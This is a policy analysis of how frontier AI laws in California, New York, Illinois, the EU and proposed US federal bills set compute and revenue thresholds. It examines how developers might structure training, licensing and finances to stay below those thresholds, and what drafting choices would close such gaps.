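# Designing frontier AI regulatory triggers that resist structural evasion by developers

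## What a trigger does and how current frontier AI rules set theirs

Frontier AI regulation places safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A regulatory trigger is the test in such a law that determines which developers or models the duties apply to. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws since September 2025, and members of the US Congress have proposed several bills.

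Frontier AI rules and proposals impose much the same duties but disagree over whom to cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. It finds that all nine require a developer to adopt a safety framework, publish it (redacted if need be), assess the risks of its models and act to reduce them.

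Lawmakers need a trigger because the harms they have in mind are rare and very large. The American laws concern risks such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people in a single incident, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Most firms that train AI models build nothing capable of this. Identifying those that do would take a risk assessment, which is one of the duties the law imposes on the firms it covers. So legislators use a proxy they can measure beforehand, such as the size of a training run or a company's sales.

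A trigger that relies on a proxy for risk covers some models it shouldn't and misses some it should. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and warns that under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside the regime. Some under-inclusion is unintentional, but a developer can also cause it by rearranging its affairs so that the trigger no longer covers it.

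### The four parts of a trigger

Every trigger must specify what to measure, whose activity to add up, over what period, and who decides. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* illustrates all four.

One of the two things New York measures is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. This includes the language model behind a general chatbot but not a program that only flags card fraud. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started a training run intending to use that much compute, is a "frontier developer", so the duties can apply before the run ends.

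The other quantity is annual gross revenue, and a frontier developer with more than $500 million is a "large frontier developer". All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a model and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and file a disclosure statement. The clause on civil penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also names only large frontier developers. A lab with $490 million in revenue therefore avoids the heavier duties and, on the wording of that clause, the fines for breaching the lighter ones.

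The Act's revenue test adds together the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. The compute test doesn't mention affiliates. It applies to what a "person" has trained, but the Act's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which might let the state add together the compute of two companies that split a training run.

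Revenue is measured over the preceding calendar year, so a developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028. Compute has no measurement period, because it is counted as a running total for each model.

A trigger needs someone to apply its test to each developer and someone with the separate power to change the test. In New York, developers apply the test to themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* recommends that companies first assess whether they qualify. The state office in charge will publish a list of large frontier developers, but it will draw the list from companies that have filed, so a developer that decides it doesn't qualify will not appear, even if it is wrong. In the EU, by contrast, regulators can designate a model that falls below the numerical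 threshold.

Who can change the test also varies. In California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state Department of Technology recommends new definitions, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

### What counts as structural evasion

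Structural evasion means staying outside a trigger by changing legal form, contracts, accounts or where staff work, while the risky activity continues much as before.

Suppose a company with $900 million in yearly sales is planning to train its first model above 10^26 operations. Before training, it moves its researchers and chips into a new firm, sells control of that firm to friendly investors, keeps a 40 percent stake and licenses whatever the firm builds. The new firm is a frontier developer, but with only $100 million a year in licence fees, it is not a large one. The same people train the same model on the same machines, so the public can expect the same risk. Whether the arrangement keeps the new firm out of the large category depends on whether the old company still controls it in fact, which can be hard to determine.

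Companies routinely set up subsidiaries and licences for tax, investment and liability reasons, so a definition of structural evasion based on motive would be difficult to apply. This definition is based on what has changed and what has not, which also distinguishes structural evasion from three things that resemble it.

A genuine efficiency gain can also take a developer below a compute threshold. If better methods produce an equally capable model from a tenth of the operations, the count falls but the danger may not. To a regulator this looks much like evasion, but the developer has changed its engineering rather than its legal form. Developers have every reason to seek such gains even without regulation, because operations cost money. The right response is to lower the threshold or measure something else, since a rule against avoidance would only punish good engineering. Distillation,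 which means training a smaller model to copy a larger one, is close to the border between efficiency and evasion. Maldonado points out that it yields models with much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's original Act expressly covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment removed that language.

Structural evasion differs from false reporting because every figure the developer reports is true. A developer that understates its revenue breaks the law, and auditors and penalties exist to deal with that. New York, for example, can penalise false information in a disclosure statement. But an auditor will find no fault with accounts that correctly show revenue of $480 million.

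Lobbying for a higher threshold changes the law for everybody, in public, through a vote or a regulation. It may well let through more risky activity than any corporate structure would, but the remedy is political, and better drafting of the trigger does little to help.

### The triggers as they stand in December 2026

The 10^26 threshold predates every American law that uses it. Maldonado traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued when no model on the market had reached that level, and sees no strong technical basis for it. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

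| Rule | Model test | Test for the heavier duties | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | Developer applies the test; Legislature amends it on a state department's advice | In force; signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Same | Same | Developer applies the test; Legislature amends it | Enacted; enforcement starts January 2027 |
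| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Developer applies the test | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut | No revenue or spending test | Commission can designate models below the number and can amend the number | In force; enacted 2024 |
| House FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 text | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Developer applies the test; a Commerce Department official can raise the numbers but not lower them | Bill in committee; one sponsor has since issued a revised version |

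The three state laws came to share their wording in stages. New York's Act at first covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected this test to cover a somewhat different group of companies from California's revenue test. The March amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. Illinois adopted the same threshold, and Governor JB Pritzker signed its version as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The shared threshold makes compliance simpler for companies operating in several states, but a corporate structure that evades one of the three revenue tests will probably evade the other two.

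A developer benefits more from staying below the $500 million line in Illinois than in California or New York, although the line is the same in all three states. Illinois requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), while California and New York leave outside audits optional.

The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower, so it takes in more models, but crossing it only creates a presumption that the model is covered. A developer can escape by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can change the threshold by its own legal act, and the AI Act requires it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. A developer that deliberately stays just under 10^25 therefore cannot be sure of remaining outside the rules.

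The federal bill's thresholds changed between its discussion draft and its introduction. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the draft in June as the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have exempted developers with $50 million or less in gross revenue from even the basic duties, so it would not have covered a well-funded lab with nothing yet on sale. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, moved the $50 million floor up to the "large" tier and combined it with a spending test. It also added a "very large" tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, which would have to admit licensed outside verifiers. In a press release from his office, Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said that it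 "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models".

A developer can stay out of the large tier by falling short on either half of the test. The bill tells a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set the thresholds so that they capture the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to take account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Such gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let a smaller training run produce an equally dangerous model. But the Under Secretary may only raise that threshold, so lowering it would require Congress to act.

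The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that Obernolte was not formally on the new bill. They also described two rivals: the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

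The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. A developer that found a way around the federal trigger would then have faced no state trigger. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. If that remains true, a developer trying to evade regulation would have to stay outside several differently designed triggers at once.

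### The parallel with merger control

The frontier AI laws are too new to show how developers respond to them. New York's has yet to take effect, and Illinois's is five months old. Merger control, the branch of competition law under which an authority reviews company takeovers and can block them, has a much longer record. It also depends on triggers, because no authority can examine every deal. Firms often have strong reasons to avoid review.

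Three merger control tests resemble triggers in AI law. Turnover thresholds, which look at the merging firms' sales, resemble revenue triggers. Both treat sales as a sign of importance, and both can miss a firm that matters long before it sells much, such as a drug start-up with one promising compound or a lab with a powerful unreleased model. Deal-value thresholds, which look at the price a buyer pays, resemble spending triggers. Both rely on money that informed people have put in, on the theory that it shows up earlier than sales do. Flexible jurisdiction tests, which let an authority review a deal below the fixed thresholds on a qualitative standard, resemble designation, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model that falls short of 10^25 operations.

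Competition authorities do not count anything like the physical work that goes into a product, so merger history offers little evidence about how developers might keep an operation count low. A merger's price is also only loosely comparable to a lab's AI spending. Two parties settle a price in one contract and can adjust it, whereas a lab's AI spending runs through many invoices over several years. Spending is probably harder to trim to a target, and easier to dispute because somebody must judge which costs are for AI development.

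The parallel with merger control is weakest on time, because merger control reviews a single transaction while AI rules impose duties for as long as the developer qualifies. New York, for example, requires a yearly framework review, risk summaries normally every three months, and a renewed disclosure statement at least every two years. A company structuring a takeover to avoid a merger threshold has to stay under it only once. An AI developer has to stay under its threshold every calendar year, or every month under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which retests on the first of the month. Moving some income from December to January therefore delays New York's duties by twelve months at most. A licence or a change of ownership can last indefinitely, so lasting arrangements like these are the main concern in AI law.

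Continuing duties also let a regulator catch a developer it missed earlier. A merger authority that misses a deal may find the two businesses very hard to separate afterwards, while an AI regulator that misses a developer one year can cover it the next, though a model released in the meantime may be impossible to recall. But a developer can be harder to spot than a takeover. A takeover has a signing date, a seller and often a press announcement, whereas a developer can cross 10^26 operations without anyone outside the company knowing.

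Merging firms also have a stronger motive for evasion than AI developers do, at least for now. A merging firm may be trying to escape a prohibition that would kill the deal. The state AI laws mostly require paperwork and disclosure, with fines that are small next to $500 million in revenue, and probably few companies would reorganise themselves to avoid that. The federal proposals would give developers much the same reason to stay outside the trigger as a company with a doubtful merger. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

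## Compute triggers: what is counted and how the count can be kept low

All three American state laws first apply a 10^26 compute test, so a developer that keeps its count below that number avoids both the light and heavy duties, however large its revenue. The evidence on how a developer might keep its count low comes from the wording of the laws and from estimates of how far developers can cut training compute without losing capability.

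### How a developer arrives at the figure

Developers estimate training compute rather than measuring it directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for doing so. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will apply the AI Act.

One method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by each chip's peak speed, and by utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips reached on average. Suppose a lab runs 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The Commission's own examples put this chip's peak at 989 trillion operations per second and assume 50 percent utilisation:

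26,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

That is almost exactly the American threshold. The total would be 9 × 10^25 at 45 percent utilisation and 1.1 × 10^26 at 55 percent, and the state laws would cover the lab only in the second case.

The other method starts from the model's design. For a large language model, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the developer should count only the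 parameters used.

In the EU, a developer may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports, as long as it documents its assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. California's definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, prescribes no method or margin of error, so a developer close to 10^26 can pick whichever defensible method gives the lowest figure.

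### Which work goes into the total

Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, a single long run on a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples before using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They also use compute outside the model's own training to generate synthetic training data, train a larger "teacher" model for the main model to learn from, and try out versions they later abandon.

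There was no agreed standard for how much compute to count when *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology* published *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. According to the article, estimates usually covered only the final pre-training run.

California's count is wider, as it must include the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs. The list follows the words "shall include", so the state could argue that it is only a minimum, while a developer could argue that it is complete. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the amended RAISE Act, has the same wording. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives is nearly the same, but uses "includes" instead of "shall include" and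 "substantial" instead of "material".

The EU guidelines start from a broader principle, that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This brings in synthetic data, including the part that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But the guidelines also list exclusions:

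- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something
- the models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of any teacher model
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible

The last exclusion exists because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. But the wording isn't limited to data published by others, so a developer could apparently release its own synthetic data set and exclude the compute used to generate it.

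### Splitting the work between runs and companies

The simplest way to lower a count is to describe one long training run as several short ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that President Biden's 2023 order left room for this because it didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have stopped training just below 10^26 operations and continued under the name of fine-tuning. California and New York have closed this route for a single developer by counting later work toward the original run's total. The EU has too, since its guidelines treat everything a developer does after the main run starts as work on the same model.

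Splitting the work between two companies is a more promising way to avoid the trigger. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, so it is a frontier model. But neither company used enough compute to pass the threshold itself, so on a literal reading there is no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report on the model or tell the state about an incident.

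New York's "acting in concert" wording might still let the state add the two companies' compute together. California's definitions include nothing similar, and neither state's affiliate rule extends to compute. The July federal text omits the words about how much compute the person has used, so the second company would have a weaker argument under it.

### Starting from another firm's model

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, the party that owes the legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The measure is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with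 systemic risk.

A company that modifies a model with systemic risk and passes the one-third mark takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission admitted in 2025 that few modifications would reach that mark.

The one-third rule has two gaps. If the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, another company can use almost 2 × 10^25 to modify it without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with just over 10^25 would be presumed to carry systemic risk. If the original was trained with 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, a company that adds 2 × 10^24 produces a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations behind it. The original model was below the threshold, and the second company isn't a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission describes the one-third mark as indicative, so it could still argue that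 a particular change was significant enough to make the company a provider.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold of 15 percent. Using a published formula for how a language model's error falls as training compute rises, they calculate that 14.4 percent more compute cuts error by 2 percent, an improvement too large to be chance. By the same formula, a one-third increase cuts error by about 4 percent, so changes below the EU's one-third threshold can be clearly measurable. Both thresholds assume that the extra compute goes into general training. Targeted training can achieve much more with less compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved some skills using between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original compute.

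The one-third figure comes from the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, reports further Commission guidance on general-purpose models this year but gives two different dates for it. The update's summary of that guidance doesn't cover modification, so a company planning around the one-third mark should check the Commission's latest text.

### Distillation

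Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model, is ordinary practice. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Drawing also on related techniques for reusing trained models, they assume that developers can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. With a tenfold cut, a developer could get the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations from a run of 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" version, in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student.

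In the EU, the student model's total includes the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher model, which is usually far larger. The developer might still have duties for the hidden teacher, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if it is essential to an internal process for providing a product.

California's law covers a developer that trains an unreleased teacher model with more than 10^26 operations, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases one. But the student model trained on the teacher's outputs isn't a frontier model, so the developer can sell it without a transparency report and doesn't have to cover it in its safety framework. If a separate company trains the teacher and sells only its outputs, the company that makes the student may have no duties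 under the law.

According to the National Law Review, New York's original Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation took more than $5 million of compute. In the New York State Senate's text, the clause covered only "supervised" techniques that train a smaller model, so it would have missed a student model as large as its teacher, and probably also one that learned by reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge. The clause could also have covered many lightweight commercial models that pose little danger.

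The governor negotiated the March amendment with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped the clause when it adopted California's definition. New York now has the same gap as California.

### Moving effort from training to inference

Inference means running a finished model to answer a request. A developer or user can improve the answers by using more compute at this stage, for example by having the model produce many attempts and choosing the best. A smaller training run can then be enough to get the same result.

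Pistillo and Villalobos estimated the exchange rate between training and inference compute in early 2025, relying mainly on a 2023 analysis that Villalobos co-wrote. Their baseline is the inference compute of a model with the most efficient balance of size and training data. Using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline on each request reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. Most abilities stop improving with more inference than this, but in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the baseline reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

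These estimates come mostly from models that predate today's reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of steps before answering. The rates for current models could be quite different.

Neither the state laws nor the EU guidelines count compute used to answer users. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into its training equivalent and add it to the total. This would be hard to enforce because hundreds of models are large enough to reach the threshold that way in mathematics and coding. Timing is also a problem, because whoever runs the model decides how much inference to use. Once a developer has released a model for download, anyone can make that decision, long after the developer has worked out whether the law applies.

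Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that cost may limit the problem, since heavy inference makes every request more expensive. That is a good reason to think a company serving millions of people won't use heavy inference to avoid regulation. It is less reassuring about catastrophic misuse, where someone might need only a few very good answers and be willing to pay for them.

### Seven principles for counting

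Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for a count that is harder to game:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that go into a project, including teacher models, data generation and abandoned versions.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got for free, because it is often impossible to trace what went into them and everyone else has them too. A developer's own recent releases, for instance from the six months before the project began, may need to count.
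3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, so that the threshold doesn't discourage it.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly.

Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model that V3 had learned from. The example also shows how hard the first principle would be to apply, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, and an accountant would struggle to decide which model some of the compute belongs to.

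They also define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, which would deal with the split between two companies described above. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a much narrower count that leaves out abandoned versions.

The sixth principle matters because a developer facing two tests joined by "and" can avoid the rule by failing whichever is easier to fail. This happened with US export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing power of its restricted A100 chip but slower connections, and so fell outside the rule. A year later the department dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 under the controls.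 New York's original definition had a similar weakness, since an ordinary model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The March amendment dropped the cost test.

### One model, counted two ways

The counting rule can decide whether a law applies. Suppose company A trains a base model and licenses it to company B. Company B trains a teacher model, uses it to generate private training data, and improves the base model with that data and with reinforcement learning, abandoning a few attempts along the way. The narrow count below includes only the work named in California's definition. The broad count follows Casper and colleagues. Figures are in units of 10^25 operations, so the American threshold is 10.

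| Work | Company | Narrow count | EU guidelines | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Generating private training data | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training the teacher | B | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Abandoned attempts | B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **8.5** | **9.0** | **14.0** |

The model is 15 percent below the American threshold under the narrow count and 40 percent above it under the broad count. The EU column assumes that the abandoned attempts helped only through what the staff learned from them, which the Commission might dispute.

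Even with the broad count, a law that measures each company's compute separately would cover neither company, because company B used 8.0 of the 14.0 units and company A used 6.0. The law also has to add the companies' compute together or count the model that B licensed as part of B's total.

In the EU, the arrangement exempts neither company from the systemic-risk duties. Company A's base model is at six times the threshold, and company B has used half as much compute as company A, well over the one-third limit. Company B could avoid the duties by keeping its own share below 2.0 units.

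### Whether compute triggers are worth keeping

The best argument for compute as a defense against structural evasion is that changing ownership or contracts does not change how many operations went into a model. If the law adds up the operations behind each model and makes whoever releases it answerable for the total, companies gain nothing by splitting the work between them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists other advantages: a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and the cost of large runs keeps small firms and universities below the threshold. California has asked its Department of Technology to look for the first two, advance notice and outside verification, when it recommends new definitions.

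Although computing operations are physical, deciding which ones belong to a model is a matter of accounting, as the table shows. This is more a reason to improve the counting rules than to stop counting compute.

The argument against compute triggers is that training compute becomes a worse measure of danger every year. The same article cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace has held for the 37 months since Biden's order in October 2023, compute needs have halved about four times, and matching a 10^26 model of that time would now take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU threshold. Distillation and heavy inference further reduce the training compute needed. Small firms could then build models as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023 and fall below the thresholds without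 trying to evade them.

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that the threshold is only a first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. They argue that leading developers compete to have the best model, so few would give up most of their compute to avoid some paperwork, and that when their methods improve, they usually train something bigger. This is fairly convincing for the leading labs but weaker for a company content to be a year behind, because a model doesn't have to be the best to help someone build a weapon. Capability tests might catch such a company, but a regulator still needs a simple way to decide whom to test.

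A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the growth in total AI compute and how developers would divide it between large and small models. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and two were above the American threshold of 10^26. By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning expected 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold (median 165) and 45 to 148 above the American one (median 81). Their data cover only notable models, so the true numbers may be higher. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

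Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would qualify, since that would depend on how much compute its rivals used. A model could also drop out of coverage because somebody else had trained a much larger one, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

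## Revenue and spending triggers: which money counts and over what period

Under the three state laws, a developer above the compute threshold takes on the heavier duties only if it also meets the $500 million revenue test. Revenue is a sign of what a developer can afford, and the test is meant to spare small firms the cost of writing safety frameworks and risk summaries.

According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, an earlier version of California's bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and raising it to $500 million was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

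### Well-funded labs with almost no sales

A revenue test misses a lab that has raised a lot of money but sells almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product on sale. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in mid-2025 before it had released anything.

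If a lab in that position trained a model above 10^26 operations, California would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer. When it released the model, the lab would have to publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of this information concerns catastrophic risk. A lab that used the model only in-house wouldn't have to publish any of it, because the duty applies when a developer makes a model available to a third party.

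*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points to evidence that internal models can reach dangerous capability thresholds before release. It would therefore apply its safety standards to internal use.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post by a critic of the California bill, objects to revenue tests on the grounds that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a small start-up trains it. The post treats the exemption for smaller companies as a political compromise, and cites the Legislature's own findings that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

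The test can also cover companies for which AI is a sideline, because it counts all of a company's revenue. The same post cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would face the heavier duties if it trained a frontier model. Nearly all of them will license one instead, so this is a smaller problem than the labs the test misses.

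### Six formulas

The FRONTIER Act's July test for large developers sets thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending. Both are totals over the preceding 36 months, averaging about $17 million and $333 million a year. The thresholds for the "very large" tier, $5 billion and $10 billion, are also 36-month totals.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Counting only AI revenue would exclude the banks and retailers. The $500 million threshold would rise with inflation. All six formulas would cover Anthropic itself.

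ARI's blueprint would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. It has no revenue test. New York's original Act also used a $100 million threshold, but its text, in the New York State Legislature's *S. 6953--B*, counted only the compute cost of training frontier models and set no time limit. A developer that crossed the threshold would therefore have stayed above it permanently.

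*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes dropping the model test. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Three hypothetical developers show how much these formulas differ. Alder is a research lab with one small contract, Birch is a start-up that sells a coding assistant, and Cedar is a retail chain that has built its own model. Each plans to spend as much on AI this year as it did last year.

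| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Gross revenue, last calendar year | $3 million | $800 million | $30 billion |
| AI revenue, last calendar year | $3 million | $800 million | None |
| Gross revenue, past 36 months | $10 million | $1.1 billion | $85 billion |
| AI development spending, last calendar year | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $400 million |
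| AI development spending, past 36 months | $2 billion | $600 million | $1.1 billion |
| Training spending, past year | $500 million | $90 million | $160 million |
| Compute cost of frontier models to date | $700 million | $150 million | $160 million |

All three pass every compute test, so the result depends on money alone.

| Formula | Money test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Over $500 million gross revenue, preceding calendar year | No | Yes | Yes |
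| FRONTIER Act, July text (large tier) | Over $50 million gross revenue **and** at least $1 billion AI development spending, past 36 months | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Over $500 million AI revenue **or** over $1 billion AI research spending, in a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARI | At least $100 million training spending, past year | Yes | No | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act | Over $100 million compute cost of frontier models, no time limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
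| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion AI research spending, last calendar year or planned for this one | Yes | No | No |

No two formulas give the same result. Alder has trained the largest model and spends the most on AI, but the state laws and the July federal bill don't cover it.

### How "and" and "or" change the result

The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that meet both its revenue and spending tests, so Alder is exempt because of its revenue and Birch because of its spending. Anthropic's proposal covers developers that meet either test, so a developer is exempt only if it meets neither, as is the case for Cedar.

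The FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue floor is odd because revenue floors normally protect small firms, and a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years isn't small. The floor exempts only developers that have spent at least $1 billion and have sales of $50 million or less. These are the well-funded labs that revenue tests already miss.

Few companies would turn away customers to stay under a revenue floor. But a lab that is years from a product is already under it, and may be able to stay there by taking money in another form. A drug company that wanted a lab's help could buy shares in the lab instead of paying for a service, and the purchase wouldn't count as revenue unless the lab's auditors decided that part of the price was a fee for the service.

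Replacing "and" with "or" would go too far, since any frontier developer with about $17 million a year in sales would then count as large. Deleting the revenue floor would be enough to cover Alder.

### Calendar years and rolling windows

A calendar-year test is slow to register growth, and AI companies can grow very fast. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* that OpenAI's annualized revenue more than doubled in about six months.

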